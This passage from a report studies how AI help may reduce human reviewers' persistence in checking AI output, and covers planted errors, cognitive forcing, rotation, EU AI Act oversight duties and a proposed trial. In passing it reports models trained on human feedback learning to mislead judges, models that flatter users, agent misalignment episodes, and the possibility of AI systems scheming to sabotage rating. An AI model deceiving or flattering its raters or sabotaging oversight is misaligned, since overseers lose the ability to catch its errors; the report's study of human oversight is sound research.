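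Raters would also tend to abandon the sentences they find hardest, many of which they would have got wrong anyway. If they would have scored 50% on those sentences and the AI was still right on 60.5% of them, using the AI's verdict instead would slightly raise overall accuracy.

But overall accuracy is a poor measure of what oversight loses. The AI was wrong on about 111 of the routed sentences. At the second wave's rate of 61.5%, unaided raters would correct about 68 of these mistakes. If they left a tenth of the sentences to the AI, about 7 of those corrections would be lost. A developer that watched only overall accuracy would see almost no change, because the AI would also get some sentences right that the raters would get wrong.

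### Stopping a little sooner

A reviewer who never skips an item may still spend less time on each. Lijo's model of checking suggests what this could cost. In the model, a worker keeps looking for an error until another minute is no longer worth it. She ends up letting errors through at a fixed rate:

share of items with a missed error = average time to find an error × cost of a minute ÷ cost of a missed error

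Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, and missing one is as bad as losing 500 minutes of work. The reviewer will then miss an error on 1% of items. If one item in ten contains an error, reaching that rate takes about 11.5 minutes of checking per item.

If earlier AI help makes each minute of checking feel 20% more burdensome, missed errors also rise by 20%, to 1.2% of items. Yet the checker spends only 55 seconds less on each item, which a manager would hardly notice. The 20% increase in burden is an invented figure, and no experiment has measured how much AI help changes how burdensome checking feels.

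Too much trust in the AI could do more damage than this loss of persistence. In this model, a worker who believes the AI makes half as many errors as it does will miss twice as many. An organisation that sees its reviewers speeding up should therefore find out what they believe about the AI's error rate before it concludes that they have lost persistence.

### When hurried approvals become training data

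Missed errors matter more when a developer trains a model on the reviewer's verdicts. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training for more approvals then produces confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next reviewer less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever the plans that reviewers approve are not always the correct ones.

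Suppose a rater compares a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains a hidden error. She prefers the correct answer if she finds the error and the polished one if she doesn't. If she finds such errors 80% of the time, she prefers the correct answer 80% of the time, and training favours it. If that rate falls to 40%, she prefers the polished answer 60% of the time, and training favours the error instead.

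The direction of the feedback changes when the catch rate drops below half. A rater who starts at 80% and loses a tenth of her checks would still catch 72%, but one who starts at 55% could fall just below half. For some work the catch rate is already too low. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of silent defects, so feedback from reviewers like them could reward polished code over correct code even if their persistence never fell.

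*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provides evidence for part of the loop. Models trained with human feedback became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The people judging the answers had only a few minutes for each, as a hurried reviewer would.

Those models are now old, but newer work also shows people approving of things that don't serve them well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and an analysis of real conversations with Claude in which users drifted away from reality in their beliefs or actions, yet rated the conversations favourably. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, one participant described skipping a careful review because of a confidently worded summary. These findings support separate steps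 of a feedback loop, but no study has followed the whole loop, in which less persistent reviewers change a model and the changed model makes reviewers less persistent still.

The loop also has less effect where developers don't rely on human approval. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress of AI agents to training on tasks that a program can check. A hurried person can't distort that feedback, but a program that runs only the visible tests will always reward work with a defect those tests miss. Human judgement matters more in fields such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to check the work.

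Developers are also replacing human raters with AI ones. Jain and colleagues point out that people would still help train and evaluate the AI raters. One careless human judgement could then affect many ratings, but a developer would need far fewer human judgements and could spend more time on each.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues (August 2026) go further than the persistence experiments. They argue that extended use of AI wears down the attention, judgement and skill that oversight needs, and that the design of current agents makes this worse. Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces more material than they can read.

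Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions while a long plan unfolds. They also cite people's reports of failing attention, and brain recordings that showed less connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. They argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

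The comparison with search engines shows that supervising agents is hard, but not that it makes people worse. The brain recordings don't show a lost skill either, since someone who does less of the writing may need less brain activity. The objection looks right so far about the size of the effects. The persistence experiments suggest a small effect on skipping, the Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline, and Jain and colleagues' raters became more accurate as the study went on.

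It is less clear that people adapt well. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time. Some said they had become less cautious and others said checking took up more of their time, but those who answered both surveys reported a significant shift towards verification overall. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers didn't report using more kinds of checks on AI-written code than on human-written code, but did report relying less on trust and on the author's explanation. These adjustments are sensible if people really make them, but self-reports can't show whether they do, because someone who stops checking too soon doesn't know what she missed.

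Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better tools will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations only help a reader who still thinks critically about them, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or give a reviewer expertise she lacks. Jain and colleagues' raters outgrew even the most useful form of help as they gained practice, so a developer can't choose a tool once and assume it will keep working for the same people. The case for better tools is more convincing for routine checks that software can take over completely, as in Anthropic's test, where a classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

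Finally, they answer the objection that better-aligned AI will need less oversight. They reply that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training that depends on the preferences of worn-down raters may reward the behaviour that weakens oversight.

In Lijo's model, a better AI doesn't necessarily lead to fewer missed errors. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the worker in the earlier example cuts her checking from 11.5 minutes to 8 and still misses an error on 1% of items, as before. If the rate falls below 1%, she stops checking altogether. Checking less is reasonable if the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones, but it would be a mistake if the AI had stopped making trivial errors and still made the serious ones.

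### If help is always available

Mitchell and colleagues don't answer a simpler objection, that unaided persistence hardly matters if a reviewer never has to work unaided. Trattner makes a similar point in *Epistemic Transfer*, noting that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. He thinks retained ability matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, the task involves strategies they can learn, errors have serious consequences, and they are likely to face similar situations without equivalent help. Much oversight work clearly meets the first three conditions, but it is disputed whether reviewers are likely to have to work without equivalent help.

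A reviewer is more likely to get no useful help from an AI that is running than to lose access to it in an outage. An agent that wrote a silent defect because it misread the instructions may misread them again when she asks it to check, which leaves her effectively working alone on that item. Outages are rare, and an organisation can often postpone reviews until the system is back.

A second AI can help, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a separate AI reviewer may share the first one's training biases, read the same misleading documentation or repeat its assumptions. It also cites research by Tang and colleagues on episodes of agent misalignment, most of which (90.5%) took up effort and reduced trust without causing irreversible harm. In 91.5% of the visible resolutions, the user had to correct the agent explicitly. This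 figure leaves out any problems that agents fixed without leaving a visible trace, so it may overstate how much they depend on people, but it still suggests that users often have to notice the problem themselves.

The calculator comparison also fails when people are deciding whether to trust the AI at all, because a calculator cannot influence how people check it. Jain and colleagues raise the possibility that future AI systems will scheme and sabotage the rating process. If that happened, help from those systems could not settle whether they were trustworthy, and someone would need to be able and willing to investigate without that help.

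The persistence effect may not carry over to oversight work. Liu and colleagues took the chatbot away, whereas a reviewer who gets stuck can ask it another question. She might then keep going longer, or she might accept the second answer because she is tired. Researchers could test this by leaving the assistant on, making it unhelpful on a few hard items, and recording how long people keep looking for errors.

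### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's output, and override or disregard that output. The article also requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias.

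Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. Jain and colleagues told their raters during training that the assistant made mistakes, and repeated the warning on the screen, but raters still followed its wrong verdicts. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can also stop looking too soon. Article 14 does not set a minimum rate for catching errors or require anyone to test how well overseers work without the system. Trattner recommends that organisations run such tests when they buy AI systems, but does not present this as a legal duty.

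The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, the leasing industry federation Leaseurope reports.

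Medical devices are among those products, so the later date should apply to much of the software that marks mammograms or colonoscopy images. The uses that the National Law Review names do not include rating chatbot answers or reviewing code, so much of the oversight that AI developers depend on may fall outside Article 14.

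## Measures that keep reviewers working on hard cases

Jain and colleagues' raters followed wrong verdicts despite repeated warnings, so an organisation that wants careful review has to change the work itself. Pay, time allowances, breaks and planted errors mainly affect a reviewer's willingness to examine items closely, while practice without AI affects her ability to find errors. Recording her own verdict before she sees the AI's may help with both, because she has to look at the item before the AI can sway her.

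Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for keeping reviewers working on hard cases, and the evidence for them varies a lot. Researchers have tested several on people who judge AI output: recording one's own view first, choosing when to see the AI's answer, answering probing questions before approving, and earning rewards for accuracy. Airports have long used planted errors. For breaks, rotation and shifts, Mitchell and colleagues draw on other fields, citing a study of rest and vigilance, a study of bored drone operators, and the US rules on pilots' hours. They present two measures as their own new proposals: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing style changes as its reviewers tire.

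### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people who had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

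| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did far worse than those who had no AI. It hardly changed overall accuracy. The middle row, calculated from the other two, suggests that people also rejected some good advice. A loss of 5 points on the three quarters of questions where the AI was right nearly cancels a gain of 19 points on the rest. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by two to three points. Forcing could still be worthwhile where the AI's rare errors are the ones that do serious harm.

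The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a delay or optional help. Users may resist all three. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mostly helps people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking. But when the AI was wrong, forcing improved the choice of ingredient by 21 points in this group and by 17 points among the others. Only a stricter measure, which also required the best substitute for the ingredient, showed a benefit clearly limited to the first group.

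Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three of them failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate, evidence and confidence before they see a model's output, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first answer. A tired reviewer can also type any answer just to see the AI's.

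An organisation could instead have a person and an AI judge each case independently, with a person approving the final choice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this procedure did better than giving people the AI's advice and explanations, except where human accuracy was no better than a coin flip. The independent human judgement is only useful if the person makes a real attempt at the case, so this procedure depends more on persistence than giving advice does.

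One compromise is to withhold help only where the AI is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which the clinician misses a condition that is present. The researchers also knew which predictions were wrong, whereas a working system has to estimate this from the model's confidence. A reviewer who gets help on easy cases but not on hard ones is also in much the same position as Liu and colleagues' participants.

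### Asking for reasons

Requiring reviewers to explain each decision prevents them from approving an item with one click. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this requirement on 129 students who had each written a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 gave every student eight suggestions for revision, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only had to click. They accepted sound suggestions about as often (86% compared with 81%), so they had not just become more negative.

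Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. Some wrote only "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable", and some pasted the same phrase under every flawed suggestion. One suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual error. More often, they objected that the theory didn't suit their argument. Those students might have accepted an invented theory that agreed with them.

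The extra care also took time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median decision time rose from 120 seconds to 297. It rose by a similar factor among those who did. For a team with fixed hours, this could undo the benefit. Suppose a team has time to consider 100 flawed suggestions without written reasons and rejects 35 of them. If requiring reasons makes each decision take 2.4 times as long, the team gets through about 42 and rejects 25. Unless it has spare time, it should ask for reasons only on items where a miss would be serious.

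The wording of the question may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained a planted error. People who had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan over-relied on the AI less than people who had to imagine a step failing or changing. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". With only about 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

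Organisations should avoid making rejection more work than approval. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group flagged fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer, but the missed errors matter when a reviewer's job is to catch them. In Tao's experiment, by contrast, accepting a suggestion took as much writing as rejecting it.

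### Pay and time

Paying for accuracy raises V, the value of success in the earlier rule for when people keep working. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it made no difference. Most people had little hope of winning, and the task may have depended less on effort than on knowledge, which a bonus can't provide. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the rules for counting emissions.

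Rewarding each answer seems to work better. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports experiments with questions about small visual details in films, on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people who could consult the AI, this raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% and slightly reduced how often they asked for advice. But people without AI got 28% right even with no money at stake. Jain and colleagues' bonus also failed to stop raters from following wrong verdicts, so pay works better against low effort than against misplaced trust.

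Extra time helps only if people spend it looking, and making volunteers wait did not stop them from missing rare targets. A more promising approach is to let reviewers claim more time for a hard case without having it count against their output. Suppose a reviewer normally spends six minutes on each of 100 items but may spend 12 on each of the 20 hardest. She then needs 720 minutes instead of 600, so the organisation must either pay for 20% more time or accept fewer reviews. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

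### Rotation and unaided practice

Airports rotate their baggage screeners to keep them alert. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits them to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes in that time. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) cites one study at airport checkpoints in which performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

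This gives some support for keeping spells of rapid visual search, such as approving an agent's commands, short. A 20-minute limit makes less sense for code review, where a programmer may need that long to understand a single change. If she hands over a hard case halfway through, the next reviewer must start again, and both may be tempted to settle for a quick check. A team could let reviewers finish the current item before they rotate.

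Rotating people between aided and unaided work is meant to preserve skill, but the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. Unaided detection did not decline at the centre with software in half of its rooms, but it fell among the Polish doctors, who also alternated. Doing some unaided work therefore does not guarantee that doctors keep their skill, and neither study randomly varied how much unaided work they did.

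The AI's evidence raised the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters on hard sentences by 6 points, so a team that reviewed a tenth of such items without help would lose only about 0.6 points on average. The team would also regularly measure how well its reviewers work alone. The best time for unaided work may be the start of the day, because any loss of persistence should be greatest just after a session with AI. An assistant that gives hints instead of answers, as the maths tutor in the Turkish schools did, might also preserve some practice.

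### Planted errors

Planted errors give reviewers a reason to keep looking even when the AI rarely fails, because they raise the chance of finding something. Prompt feedback may also make the search feel worthwhile. The idea of planting errors is older than airport screening; Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later screener performance improves*, trace it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

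Airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to plant threats in 2.9% of bags.

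They compared screeners' catch rates on planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real items. When a screener's catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were about 1.5 times as high. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images, so a planted-error score probably overstates the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

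This is good evidence that planted errors can show who is better at finding threats, but not that they make anyone better. The catch rate on planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images look artificial, which may undermine the method. Feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat. In code review, the extra vigilance after a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task, so an occasional planted error may not keep reviewers alert for long.

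Planted errors in text or code are harder to make than images of guns because they have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Their difficulty also strongly affects the share that reviewers catch. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A team that switched from small errors to large ones would therefore appear to have much better reviewers. Teams also have to remove every planted error before the work is used or becomes training data.

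### Signs that persistence is falling

An organisation can't observe persistence directly, but four measures may change when it falls.

| Measure | Likely change if persistence falls | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on hard cases | Down | Growing skill, or easier cases |
| Share marked "cannot assess" | Up, or down if people guess instead | More caution, or more advice from the AI |
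| Disagreement with the AI | Down | A better AI, or fewer mistaken rejections |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Down | Lost skill, or harder planted errors |

Time is the easiest measure to record, but also the easiest to misread. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although slower participants did better once the analysis adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. Because dealing with an error also takes time, a fairer comparison would count only the time until the reviewer first raises a problem, or the time she spends on items she approves.

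The share of cases marked "cannot assess" can fall because reviewers are passing on an AI's guesses. In the first experiment with film questions, people who could consult an AI declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without one, even though the AI was usually wrong. A team that saw fewer "cannot assess" verdicts after introducing AI help might wrongly think its reviewers were trying harder.

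Reviewers' disagreement with the AI is informative only if the AI's quality stays constant. A team can keep it constant by saving a set of AI outputs and mixing a few, including correct ones, into each week's queue. Without correct ones, a reviewer could look more independent by rejecting work at random. For the same reason, the team should record false alarms as well as catches. The airport system recorded no usable false-alarm rate, so its data could not be used to distinguish an observant screener from one who reported threats too readily.

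The measures are more useful together. If reviewers spend less time on hard cases and catch fewer errors in them, but do as well as ever on easy ones, lower persistence is a likely cause. If they spend as much time as before but catch fewer errors, lost skill or too much trust in the AI is more likely. The team could then give the reviewers a few hard cases with plenty of time and a payment for each error caught. Their accuracy should recover if they had stopped trying, but not if they had lost the skill.

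These measures also monitor workers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may work towards the metric instead of the goal. During the US airport rollout described in Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the machines kept each screener's responses for the aviation authority. EU rules prescribe extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or punish people for their scores.

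Individual scores are often too noisy for that. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences, which means that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted images per screener. In the last half-year, when most screeners scored highly and were hard to tell apart, it took 324, and 82% of screeners had seen too few. An organisation with fewer planted errors than an airport should report results for whole teams and not use them in decisions about pay or dismissal.

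### How many planted errors a team needs

Even a team's average is noisy. Suppose that its true catch rate falls from 70% to 60% and it wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of planted errors it needs in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Each period needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or 353, planted errors; a slightly more exact formula gives about 355. At 20 planted errors a week, each period would have to last 18 weeks. The team would need most of a year to confirm that its reviewers had got worse, and by then the reviewers would have been missing more errors for months.

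A team comparing one four-week period with the next would have only 80 planted errors in each. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to about 49%, but would usually miss anything smaller. If five reviewers share the 20 weekly errors equally, each sees four a week, and detecting a 10-point fall in one reviewer would take 89 weeks per period.

Planting more errors would speed this up, but it would also make errors more common than they are in normal work. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, planting 20 errors a week requires a queue of about 690 items. In a queue of 200, those 20 would be a tenth of the items. Reviewers would learn that errors are common and search harder, but they might relax as soon as the planting stopped. Their scores would also no longer measure how they handle work in which errors are rare.

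A small team can detect a decline more easily by planting errors only in hard cases, where lower persistence should do the most damage. If the catch rate there fell from 60% to 40%, about 95 planted errors per period would be enough to detect the drop, or five weeks at 20 a week. Several teams could also pool their results. A team that can do neither should not be reassured by a steady catch rate. It should adopt simple precautions, such as regular unaided work, without waiting for proof of a decline.

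### A trial on reviewers

Researchers could test whether AI help makes reviewers give up sooner by studying people who already rate AI outputs for pay. They would first give participants a few items to judge alone, exclude anyone who couldn't do the task, and then randomly assign the rest to three groups. For 45 minutes, one group would review AI answers with an assistant, another would review the same answers alone, and the third would do unrelated work. All three would get the same advice about taking their time, which would avoid a flaw in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

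Everyone would then review 20 new hard items without help, half of them containing a planted error. They would earn money for each right verdict, lose the same amount for each wrong one, and get nothing for answering "cannot assess". The session would last a fixed time, so nobody could leave early by skipping items. The next day, everyone would return for another 20 items.

The main outcomes would be the catch rate and the share of items abandoned. An item should also count as abandoned if the reviewer approved it without opening the evidence. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), which discusses human review in hiring, also recommends recording decision time, how often people correct the AI, and how serious the remaining errors are.

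The trial would need about 2,300 people in three groups, fewer than Beck and colleagues recruited for a similar task. The two better-controlled experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest an effect on skipping of about 0.17 standard deviations. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 540 people per group, or about 780 if 30% don't return the next day. The trial might need more people if accuracy pay shrinks the effect, but it could need fewer because its 20 items measure persistence much more precisely than the three Liu and colleagues used.

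If the assisted group abandoned more items than both other groups, AI help would be the likely cause. If it did worse than the group that had reviewed alone but no worse than the group that had done unrelated work, the difference would come from missed practice. A gap that disappeared overnight would suggest a short-lived effect.

A fourth group could keep its assistant during the hard items but get no useful help from it. Few organisations could supply enough professionals for such a trial. A smaller study could instead have each professional work with AI before the test on some days and without it on others, in random order, and compare her results on the two kinds of day.
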